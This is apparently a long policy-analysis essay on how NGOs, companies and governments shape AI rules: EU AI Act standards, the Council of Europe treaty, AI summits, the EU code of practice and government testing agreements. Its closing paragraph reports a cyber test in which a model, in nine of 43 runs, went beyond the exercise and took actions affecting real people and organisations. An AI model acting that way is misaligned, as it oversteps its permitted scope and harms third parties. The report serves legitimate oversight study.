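The best-documented argument in JTC 21 was about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Large technology companies wanted Europe to use it for the Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system. The disagreement delayed work on that requirement by more than a year.

The main problem was the definition of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as something that could affect an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act treats it as possible harm to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a hiring tool earns a company €2 million a year but unfairly rejects some disabled applicants. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the company might decide that the profit outweighs the expected cost of complaints and carry on. Under the AI Act's definition, it has to reduce the harm to applicants however profitable the tool is.

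The European Commission concluded that the international standard was unsuitable. The committee went through it line by line and wrote a European standard that differs from it where the Act required it to.

In this case, an observer without a vote does seem to have affected the strictness of a standard, but that observer was the Commission. Seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21, where they attended meetings and explained the law but did not draft or vote. They also reviewed the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

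The Commission had more leverage than any NGO because it could refuse to cite the finished standard. Without citation, companies would get no presumption of conformity and would have much less reason to follow the standard. The Commission was therefore more like the constituents in Perry and Samuelson's model, who can end the talks, than like an ordinary observer.

Civil society experts may have raised the same objection first, or helped the officials see why it mattered, but there is no public evidence either way. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but the report does not link any of them to a particular change.

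CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing from the beginning and arguing for clear requirements to protect consumers. This is evidence that ANEC took part, and perhaps that the standards bodies valued its work, but the announcement does not identify a clause that ANEC changed. There also appears to be no published case in which a civil society comment demonstrably changed a draft AI standard. Such changes may well have happened without being published, since the working group would normally record them in comment forms that outsiders cannot see.

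Even when an NGO wins a change to a standard, the change may achieve less than the NGO hoped. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that standards tend to focus on processes rather than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A company might follow every required step for finding bias in its data and still sell a biased system.

### Delays and the smaller drafting group

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025. The committee missed both deadlines. In April 2025, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews that the work would extend into 2026.

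A presentation to the Council of the EU gave several reasons for the committee's delay. The subject was technically complex and had no precedent, consensus among many groups took time, and interest in AI had brought in many experts who had never drafted a standard. The last two reasons suggest that openness slowed the committee down. But the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 was largely about whether to adopt a text that technology companies preferred, and some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large companies of delaying deliberately. Having fewer civil society experts would not have prevented delays caused by companies.

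In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to be published without the formal vote after a successful public enquiry.

MLex reported in *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) that several key people involved opposed the change. Committee members warned that it could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025).

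CEN and CENELEC replied in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that the process was still open. The full working groups would see each draft and could make final comments, and the public enquiry would go ahead as usual. CEN and CENELEC said they had also consulted the four funded organisations before the decision.

These safeguards preserve the right to comment but reduce the effect comments can have. If the formal vote is skipped, the committee will address enquiry comments only in the standard's next version. For example, ANEC might object during the enquiry to a clause that lets companies choose their own measure of bias. In the usual process, the working group could rewrite the clause before the final vote. Under the October measures, the original clause could be published and give companies a presumption of conformity while the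 committee works on the revision.

An observer with few staff also loses more from a faster schedule. Suppose a consumer group has one specialist, who needs two weeks to review a draft properly. The specialist can review six drafts if they arrive over twelve weeks, but only two if all six arrive together with four weeks for comments. A company with six specialists can review all of them on either schedule.

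Choosing experts who were already active could favour ANEC, which has people in every working group, over an organisation that joined late or could only afford to monitor the work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported the October measures but did not list the members of the drafting group. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell whether the change kept observers out of the drafting or only reduced the number of people involved.

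Waiting also had a safety drawback. The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the standards were missing. The amending law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives most high-risk systems until December 2027 and those built into regulated products until August 2028. The first group therefore has 16 more months without binding requirements. A better standard might be worth the wait, but supporters of slower and more inclusive drafting need to weigh those months against its benefits.

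### The position at the end of 2026

By late 2026 only one of the requested standards had legal effect. EN 18286, on quality management systems, became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month, reports that the others were still in development. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have them ready by the end of the year. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, for which it relies on a code of practice.

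Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the secrecy. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents, much as it does for its own expert groups.

The European Commission answered that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and that it did not hold a list of affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Releasing draft material would also harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, since they sell the finished documents. The Commission added that its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI companies, whose knowledge the committee needs.

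That last argument applies to only part of the complaint. A committee could publish the names of its members' employers, or make consultants disclose their clients, without excluding anyone. The commercial argument is stronger for drafts than for minutes or membership lists, which few people would buy.

In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry and to their unusual efforts to inform people about the AI work, including a website, a LinkedIn group, and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These measures help people follow the committee's progress but don't show which organisation asked for a particular clause.

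In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the EU's Court of Justice requires public access to finished harmonised standards but has not decided whether that access extends to agendas and minutes. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society. But she also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions that the Commission is not legally bound to follow.

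The standards bodies could try this with EN 18286 at little risk, because the committee has finished the text and publishing the comments could not disrupt its drafting. If they released each comment with the name of the organisation that made it and the working group's response, a researcher could compare how often the group accepted comments from ANEC, Microsoft and the small-business representatives, and check whether the accepted changes made the requirements stricter.

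## The Council of Europe AI convention and the AI summits

While Europe was preparing its AI standards, governments were negotiating the first binding international treaty on AI at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. NGOs, companies and academics had helped governments plan the treaty, but governments excluded them from the drafting. The treaty therefore allows a rough comparison, within one organisation, of the work before and after they were excluded.

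### How the drafting closed

A preparatory committee, CAHAI, worked on the plans from 2019 to 2021. Only member states could take formal decisions, but outsiders sat in its working groups. In *Progress Report* (2021), Valcke and Villa, the co-chairs of the legal group, listed participants from the campaign groups Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, the telecoms company Telefónica and the engineering association IEEE. Three people from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American NGO, wrote in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that civil society had taken part in every meeting for two years and made substantial progress, though it didn't get everything it wanted.

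A new committee took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. In September it discussed a first text, the "zero draft", by its Swiss chair, Thomas Schneider. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) from that meeting records that the committee created a drafting group of "potential Parties" to the treaty. The group excluded NGOs and companies but admitted the United States, Canada and Japan. The Council calls these countries "observer states" because they have no vote in the Council, but they took part in these talks as negotiators.

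Participants disagreed about whether the committee had taken this decision. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organization with an observer seat, told its members in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the United States had proposed the group, with support from Canada and the UK, and that the minutes showed the proposal as approved although there had been no formal consensus. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a similar account from the news site Euractiv, whose anonymous sources said that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public and had pressed the secretariat to record the proposal as a decision.

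The list of decisions is some evidence against that accusation, because it records that the committee adopted the list before the meeting closed. In any case, the committee returned to the question in January 2023. According to the ICC note, Slovenia and Austria at first sympathised with the observers, but the UK and the EU suggested keeping the drafting group closed and the other countries agreed. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) notes the observers' concerns and confirms the decision. The drafting group began work at the same meeting.

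The United States may have asked for closed drafting, but it needed other governments to agree. Hoxtell (2025) interviewed seven people involved in the talks, including government officials, a campaigner and a company representative, for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. The European Commission initially favoured open drafting but gave way when some EU members sided with the United States and the UK.

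Officials told Hoxtell that a group made up only of states would work faster and speak more candidly, especially since countries' positions had been leaking. The committee had a tight deadline of November 2023, which it missed by four months. But governments caused some of the delay, because the Commission had held up the talks until EU members gave it a negotiating mandate in November 2022.

Observers kept their seats in the plenary, where they could speak, and they could comment on drafts in writing. However, Hoxtell found that the drafting group's documents were classified, so organisations could not show them to their members for comment. Campaigners often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure governments had noticed them. Before the last meeting, in March 2024, De Capitani predicted in *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy* that observers would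 have less than 24 hours to read the revised text.

The public, however, saw more of the text after the drafting was closed to observers. The zero draft had been restricted, but the committee published a revised version in February 2023 and two more drafts that year. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) marked which provisions the chair had proposed and delegates had not yet discussed. Outsiders could follow changes in the wording but not see which government had asked for them.

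### Three issues, before and after

The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022) contains the preparatory committee's final report, adopted in December 2021. On two of the three issues below, the treaty is clearly narrower than that report or takes the narrower option where the report left the question open.

| Issue | Preparatory report, 2021 | Zero draft, 2022 | Final text, 2024 |
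|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same scope as public bodies | Accounts conflict | Each country chooses how to deal with them |
| National security | Left open; only defence excluded | Defence excluded | Exempt, as is defence |
| Monitoring | National authorities and a committee of the parties | National and international mechanisms | National oversight and a conference of the parties |

Under Article 3 of the final text, which the Council of Europe published in 2024, each country must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it declares whether it will do so by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking other measures. If a welfare office and a bank use the same software to screen benefit claims and loan applications, the obligations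 always apply to the welfare office, but they apply to the bank only if its government has chosen to extend them to companies.

It is less clear when companies dropped out. Statewatch, which published the zero draft, wrote that the draft covered only the public sector, while ICC told its members in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that it covered companies too. The official summary, the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), supports the business group's account. It describes "additional requirements" for the public sector, which suggests that the other requirements applied more widely. Some delegations also argued in September 2022 for concentrating on public authorities, which they would have had less reason to do if the draft already did so.

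This matters for the case against closed negotiations because the chair wrote the zero draft about three months before the committee set up the drafting group. If Statewatch is right, the text already no longer covered the private sector while observers could still attend.

The preparatory committee had postponed the question of national security, noting that it might be difficult. The final treaty lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still respect international law, including human rights law.

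Monitoring changed least. The preparatory report recommended independent national supervisory authorities and a committee of the parties, and the treaty has fairly close equivalents of both. In *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023), Euractiv reported a dispute over how strong the follow-up should be and whether outside experts should take part. The treaty has no independent expert body to judge compliance, but the preparatory report had not recommended one. How monitoring works now depends largely on the rules the first parties adopt for their conference.

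Other parts of the text also became weaker. De Capitani compared the published drafts and found that a list of prohibited AI practices had disappeared, along with the distinction between significant and unacceptable risk. By December 2023, some duties to ensure a result had become, or might become, duties to "seek to ensure" it. A government could satisfy the weaker version by making a reasonable attempt, even if it failed.

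### Did closing the drafting weaken the treaty?

NGOs attended the sessions that produced the more ambitious report but not those that produced the weaker treaty. But a report that only makes recommendations commits governments to very little, so the treaty would probably have been weaker than the report even if every session had stayed open. Government participation also differed. The United States sent a consular and political assistant to the preparatory legal group, but Hoxtell reports that it and the Commission dominated the treaty negotiations. Russia had belonged to the legal group, but the Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022.

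The United States also had reasons unrelated to secrecy for opposing rules on companies. The Biden administration could direct federal agencies, but Congress had passed no law allowing it to regulate private AI generally. It said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, and Canada, Japan and the UK supported its position. The dispute reached a stalemate in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States and several allies had threatened not to sign. An NGO in the drafting group could not have made a comparable threat or given the American delegation new powers.

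The EU had less to lose from a compromise. Its own AI Act would regulate companies in all 27 member states whatever the treaty said, so a clause on companies would have changed little there. The clause would have changed the most in countries without such a law, several of which were refusing it. Hoxtell found that the Commission and many EU governments preferred a flexible treaty with more signatories to an ambitious one with few. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also connects the treatment of public and private users to the setting in which governments negotiated the treaty.

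The dispute over national security is the best evidence that closed negotiations do not fully explain the outcome. According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join and then use security as an excuse. The Commission had no mandate to accept this because EU members had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, and the United States gave way. The country that reportedly asked for closed doors therefore wanted a narrower treaty on one major issue and a wider one on the other.

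De Capitani, by contrast, writes that the United States and its allies also wanted security left out. Hoxtell's account seems more reliable because it draws on both a government negotiator and a civil society representative, who had no obvious reason to flatter the Americans. If Hoxtell is right, the outcome on each issue matched the position of the side with less room to compromise.

Closure did not hide the main dispute either, so each camp could campaign on it without being in the drafting group. In March 2024, AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), signed by dozens of organisations, asked governments to cover public and private bodies equally and reject blanket security exemptions. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, said it had always wanted private companies covered. American industry groups lobbied against this, asking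 the US secretary of state in SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* to reject binding requirements for companies.

Open drafting might still have changed clauses that no government would have left the negotiations over. An observer who heard someone propose "seek to ensure" could have asked why and offered a stronger alternative before the wording was settled, whereas campaigners who learned of the change weeks later had to persuade governments to reopen it. The published drafts show roughly when such changes happened. To test whether closing the drafting to observers caused them, a researcher would need the drafting group's records, including evidence of which governments resisted and whether any gave way because no observers were present.

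CAIDP's representatives compared the process with the Council's revision of its data protection convention, in which civil society took part. The revised treaty does cover companies, but the 1981 original already did, so governments were updating a rule instead of creating one. Observers may have helped to keep that rule, but the comparison cannot show that they would have won the same one for AI.

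### What observers gained, and the treaty since

In July 2023 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law published *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), a joint list of civil society demands. The list came before the final text, so it helps show how much the groups achieved. They wanted no blanket exemptions, mandatory and public impact assessments, clear criteria for banning unacceptable systems, and strong oversight and redress. They did not get their demand on exemptions, and the treaty only requires countries to assess whether bans are needed. They had more success with impact assessments and redress, though the treaty leaves much of the detail to national law.

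Hoxtell credits civil society with helping to secure the duty to assess impacts, the reference to human rights in the national security clause, and passages on the environment in the treaty's official commentary. A government negotiator agreed that civil society's arguments had affected the wording. But the zero draft already had a chapter on impact assessments, so the campaigners' achievement there may have been to keep governments from deleting the duty, rather than to get it added.

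Companies were also excluded from the drafting group, but this seems to have bothered them less. Hoxtell found that they said little once they realised the treaty would create no direct obligations for them. Fewer came to the plenaries after July 2023. Excluding both sides affects them differently if one already likes the direction of the text.

The Council of Europe adopted the treaty in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. By September 2025 it had 17 signatories, including the United States, the UK, Canada, Japan and the EU, which counts as one. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It had not reached that number by November 2025. Hoxtell thought then that it probably would, but that the United States was highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. Governments may therefore have narrowed the treaty partly to win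 the signature of a country that will never ratify it.

The negotiating committee's mandate ended in 2025, and its successor first met in April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). Observers' next chance to affect the treaty will come when the parties write the rules for their conference. CAIDP had objected to the secret drafting and the security exemption, but it called the treaty a milestone and wanted it to lead to comprehensive international monitoring.

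### Four summits

The AI summits have produced declarations instead of treaties. These declarations are not legally binding and do not require ratification. At all four summits, government officials negotiated the declaration, while outsiders mainly took part in the discussions around it.

The UK held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited a fairly small group of governments, companies, academics and civil society organisations. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the people most affected by AI had been left out. On the first day, the British government published a declaration by the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China. Officials had agreed the text beforehand, so nothing scientists said at Bletchley could have changed it. On the second day, the prime minister met a smaller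 group of governments and company leaders.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments accepted that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to work together on identifying risks and to develop their own policies, but they set no deadlines and no limits on AI development.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 was more specific. Leaders from ten countries and the EU met by video and issued a declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals in time for the next summit. Some academics and civil society groups joined the ministers' discussions, but the leaders' session was mostly limited to governments and a few companies. AI companies also made separate safety commitments at the summit.

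The hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 widened both the guest list and the subject. More than a thousand people attended, and an online consultation before the summit drew thousands of responses. The declaration dealt largely with access to AI, sustainability and the public interest, and it contained none of the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that China signed but the United States and the UK did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry.

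India's summit in February 2026 was by far the largest, with a public exhibition as well as meetings of leaders, companies and researchers. Nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, the UK and China. The declaration encouraged voluntary cooperation, such as sharing tools and good practice for trustworthy AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

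| Summit | Outsiders' access | Support for the main text | Most specific safety language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Small invited group | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperation on identifying the risks of advanced models |
| Seoul, 2024 | Limited, mostly on the second day | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | Work on thresholds for severe risk, with proposals due by Paris |
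| Paris, 2025 | More than a thousand participants | About 60, without the United States or the UK | General support for safe and trustworthy AI |
| Delhi, 2026 | Mass attendance | Nearly 90 | Voluntary sharing of tools and practices |

The two smaller summits, which gave less access, had more specific language on safety than the two larger ones. But even if size and specificity were unrelated, the two smallest of four summits would be the two most specific one time in six.

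Several other things changed at the same time. The smaller summits were also earlier, with fewer signatories and a different American president. The hosts had different aims. The UK organised its meeting around the dangers of advanced AI, while France and India wanted to discuss investment, development and public benefits. An increase from 28 signatories to nearly 90 could make a text vaguer even if no outsider attended.

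More importantly, the attendance figures do not measure access to the drafting. Campaigners who spoke on panels in Delhi had no more access to it than those who did not attend. Because this access hardly varied between the four summits, they provide little evidence of how observers would affect a declaration if governments let them into the negotiations.

The Geneva summit could provide better evidence if Switzerland admitted a few scientists to only some drafting sessions and published the successive drafts afterwards.

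### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have given scientists a different role in the summits. At Bletchley, governments agreed to support an assessment of the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full International AI Safety Report before Paris, and the second before Delhi. About a hundred experts contribute to each full report, and some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD have nominated people to advise them.

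The scientists have the final say over the report's content, whereas governments approve the summary of a UN climate assessment line by line. In return, the report makes no policy recommendations. The scientists can write, for example, that a safety test often misses dangerous abilities, but not that governments should ban the release of a model that fails the test.

This gives the writers more independence than the government experts who worked on the nuclear test ban had, but ties their work less closely to a decision. The ozone panels' findings fed into scheduled reviews of the controls, whereas no summit declaration obliges governments to change anything when the AI report finds a new risk. The report also fits the summits' timetable poorly, since the first full version appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit, when officials were already well into their work on the declaration.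 Rietig's climate research suggests that advice given so late has little effect.

The Paris declaration shows that good evidence may not be enough to secure strong commitments. Governments had just received the most thorough international assessment of AI risk yet, but they adopted less specific language on safety than their ministers had in Seoul. The report may still have influenced national policies or prevented a weaker text. But negotiators do not have to respond to advice from outside the negotiations, whereas a scientist in the drafting session could at least have asked them why the thresholds had disappeared.

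### The UN dialogue and scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to involve many more countries. One is a panel of 40 scientists who serve as individuals and produce an annual report that is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments, companies, academics and civil society exchange views. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

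The dialogue gives outsiders a more regular place than the summits do, but it produces a summary by the co-chairs, not a negotiated agreement. Observers may find it easier to get in because governments have less to lose. This creates the selection problem again, since a researcher who compared this forum with the Strasbourg drafting group might conclude that openness produces weak results, when governments had closed only the talks that could bind them.

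The panel could be more useful if negotiators sent it specific questions, as they did with the ozone panels. Governments would also need to accept it as a source of advice. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an American statement opposing UN involvement as a sharper break with past policy than the refusal to sign in Paris. Under earlier administrations, the United States had backed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe treaty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) discusses how far apart the United States and China had moved by the summer of 2026. Even if the panel's scientists agree about a risk, the two governments with the most advanced AI may disagree about whether the UN should discuss it.

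### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have nevertheless talked directly. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

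The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). That agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

Without a text, it is hard to say what either government has promised. Suppose an officer approves a category of targets in the morning, and an AI system selects and attacks 50 of them that afternoon. One government might consider that approval sufficient, while the other might think a person should approve each attack. Both could claim to be keeping the agreement. In 2024, by contrast, both governments recorded in their accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That statement was not binding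 either, but it was in writing and covered a much narrower set of decisions.

Privacy may have helped the two presidents discuss the subject at all. Each has domestic critics who would object to a concession, and neither would want to negotiate over military systems in front of the other's experts or an NGO. But they could keep the conversation private and still publish what they agreed. A one-sentence joint definition of "involved" would let scientists work out what a government could verify and whether either country's weapons already broke the rule.

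## Agreements between AI companies and governments

Governments also negotiate with the companies that build the most capable AI models. These talks usually involve one government and one company, or a handful of companies. Unlike treaty conferences, they have no plenary for observers to watch and no observer status to apply for. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A company will not explain its training methods in front of competitors, and publishing a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might itself help someone make one. In some cases the public never sees the full text of the agreement.

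The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the main exception. The European Commission invited NGOs and academics to comment throughout, published three drafts, and put independent experts in charge of the wording.

### Drafting the EU code

General-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The EU's AI Act requires their providers to document them and, if a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk. The code of practice sets out how providers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties apply either way, so a company that refuses has to show the Commission by other means that it complies.

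The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly a thousand people joined the online opening plenary on 30 September 2024. The experts released drafts in November, December and March and took written comments on each. They finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

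In Strasbourg, governments wrote the AI treaty and campaigners commented on it. Here neither the companies nor the NGOs wrote the code, and both had to persuade the same experts. But the companies had an advantage over the NGOs, because the code would have achieved little if no major developer signed it.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, and smaller meetings give each participant more time to speak. If 300 people shared a two-hour working group meeting equally, each would have 24 seconds, and 20 providers sharing a two-hour workshop would have six minutes each. The Act lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while NGOs, academics and others "may support the process".

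Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access. Reporters Without Borders left the process that spring, objecting to the industry's influence and to the draft's neglect of threats to reliable information.

Companies already had the access they needed, and their public complaints were mostly about the content. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, said the March draft's transparency duties threatened trade secrets and objected that the draft still included burdensome external risk assessments. There is a reasonable case for the separate workshops, because the chairs needed to know which tests were feasible and companies were unlikely to discuss unreleased models in front of several hundred people. But neither reason explains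 why two or three NGO representatives could not have attended under a promise of confidentiality.

### Three provisions in successive drafts

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Independent expert assessment where appropriate | Outside assessment of systemic risks before release, with exceptions | Outside model evaluations, with exceptions |
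| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Four; discrimination becomes optional | The same four, plus a duty to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights |
| Publication of safety documents | As full as possible, with redactions | Where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The requirement for external evaluation became firmer between the first draft and the third, then narrower in the final text. The third draft, from March, asked outsiders to assess the risk as a whole, which could include the company's safeguards and reasoning as well as what the model can do. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, quote the final wording, which requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct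 model evaluations", meaning tests of what a model can do.

The final code has two main exceptions to outside evaluation. A company can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searches early and finds nobody qualified. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. If a company releases five versions of a model in a year and treats the last four as similar to the first, outsiders might test only one.

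How much this duty adds depends on the company. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that the US and UK government institutes and three independent organisations had tested early versions of its o3 model. The duty therefore has little depth for OpenAI, which was already doing much of what the code requires. It adds more for a signatory that had never let outsiders test a model before release.

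Discrimination was still on the list of required risks in the second draft. When the third draft moved it to the optional list, NGOs protested, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The legal argument for the change was that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, while a small hiring tool can also discriminate. The final code partly reversed the change by requiring companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

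The final text has weaker terms about publication than the first draft. A researcher needs the test results and the method to check a company's claim that a model is safe, but a summary might give only the conclusion.

Outsiders can see these changes more easily than those in most of the negotiations described so far, but they can't tell whose comments caused them because no public record matches each comment to a change. The experts published no further draft between March and July, so NGOs had no new text to comment on in the last four months. The US government added to the pressure from companies by writing to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the code.

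External evaluation stayed in the code even though the industry had opposed it, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act. These outcomes don't fit a simple account in which the providers' workshops greatly weakened the text. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most other leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the whole code.

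### Who takes part now

A taskforce of the companies that signed the code, chaired by the AI Office, now discusses how to apply it. NGOs could comment on every draft of the code but have no seats on the taskforce. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, but they advise the regulator and do not represent the NGOs.

This reverses the usual order in environmental treaties, where governments often draft in private and admit observers to later meetings. The order matters because the code leaves many questions to be decided later, such as how similar two models must be before the second can go without an outside evaluation. If the taskforce interprets similarity loosely, the duty to evaluate could shrink without any change to the text.

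### The White House and Seoul commitments

The US government used a quicker process. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. The White House published the final text but no drafts, and it did not hold an open consultation like the EU's.

The text had eight commitments, including testing models internally and externally before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. Several applied only to models more powerful than any available at the time. The companies did not say how much testing they would do, who would do it or what result would stop a release.

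In 2025, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company that had excellent security but never described it would also get zero. But the public had no other way to check, because the commitments gave outsiders no right to inspect.

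The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies at first, and later 20, promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each company was to state in its framework what level of risk it would find intolerable, and it promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. The British and South Korean governments published the text but, again, did not publish any drafts.

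A deadline makes compliance easier to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, counted 12 companies that had published a safety policy by the spring of 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported its own progress shortly before the Paris summit. But the companies chose their own thresholds, so a company that set them very high could keep its promise without changing its practices.

Vague wording also makes a breach hard to establish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report for several weeks. About 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. The commitments called for public transparency but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so both sides could cite them in support of their position.

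The EU code is more detailed than either set of commitments, but NGO involvement explains at most part of the difference. The code came later, when companies had more experience of testing. The Commission also had a law behind it, whereas a company that walked out of the White House talks could carry on as before.

The White House obtained further pledges from companies in September 2026. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, they promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This wording could cover both a team that works in a company's office for a year and a consultant hired for a week.

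### Testing agreements with governments

Agreements that let government scientists test models are the least public. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, several companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of the leading companies had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Without published terms, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had broken a promise.

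In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute published a press release but not the agreements, so outsiders do not know how much notice a company must give or what happens if the testers find something alarming. Thirty days with a new model and a right to object would give the institute a much stronger check on a company than two days and no such right.

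The arrangements remain voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents them as a collaboration on security, and the company told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". This gives the company much of the control over what the public learns. Some details of a test of whether a model can attack a power grid are legitimately secret, but that does not explain why the notice period is secret.

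A testing agreement does not always keep bad news private. On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on its tests of Claude Mythos 5. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time, so the report was embarrassing for both the institute and Anthropic.

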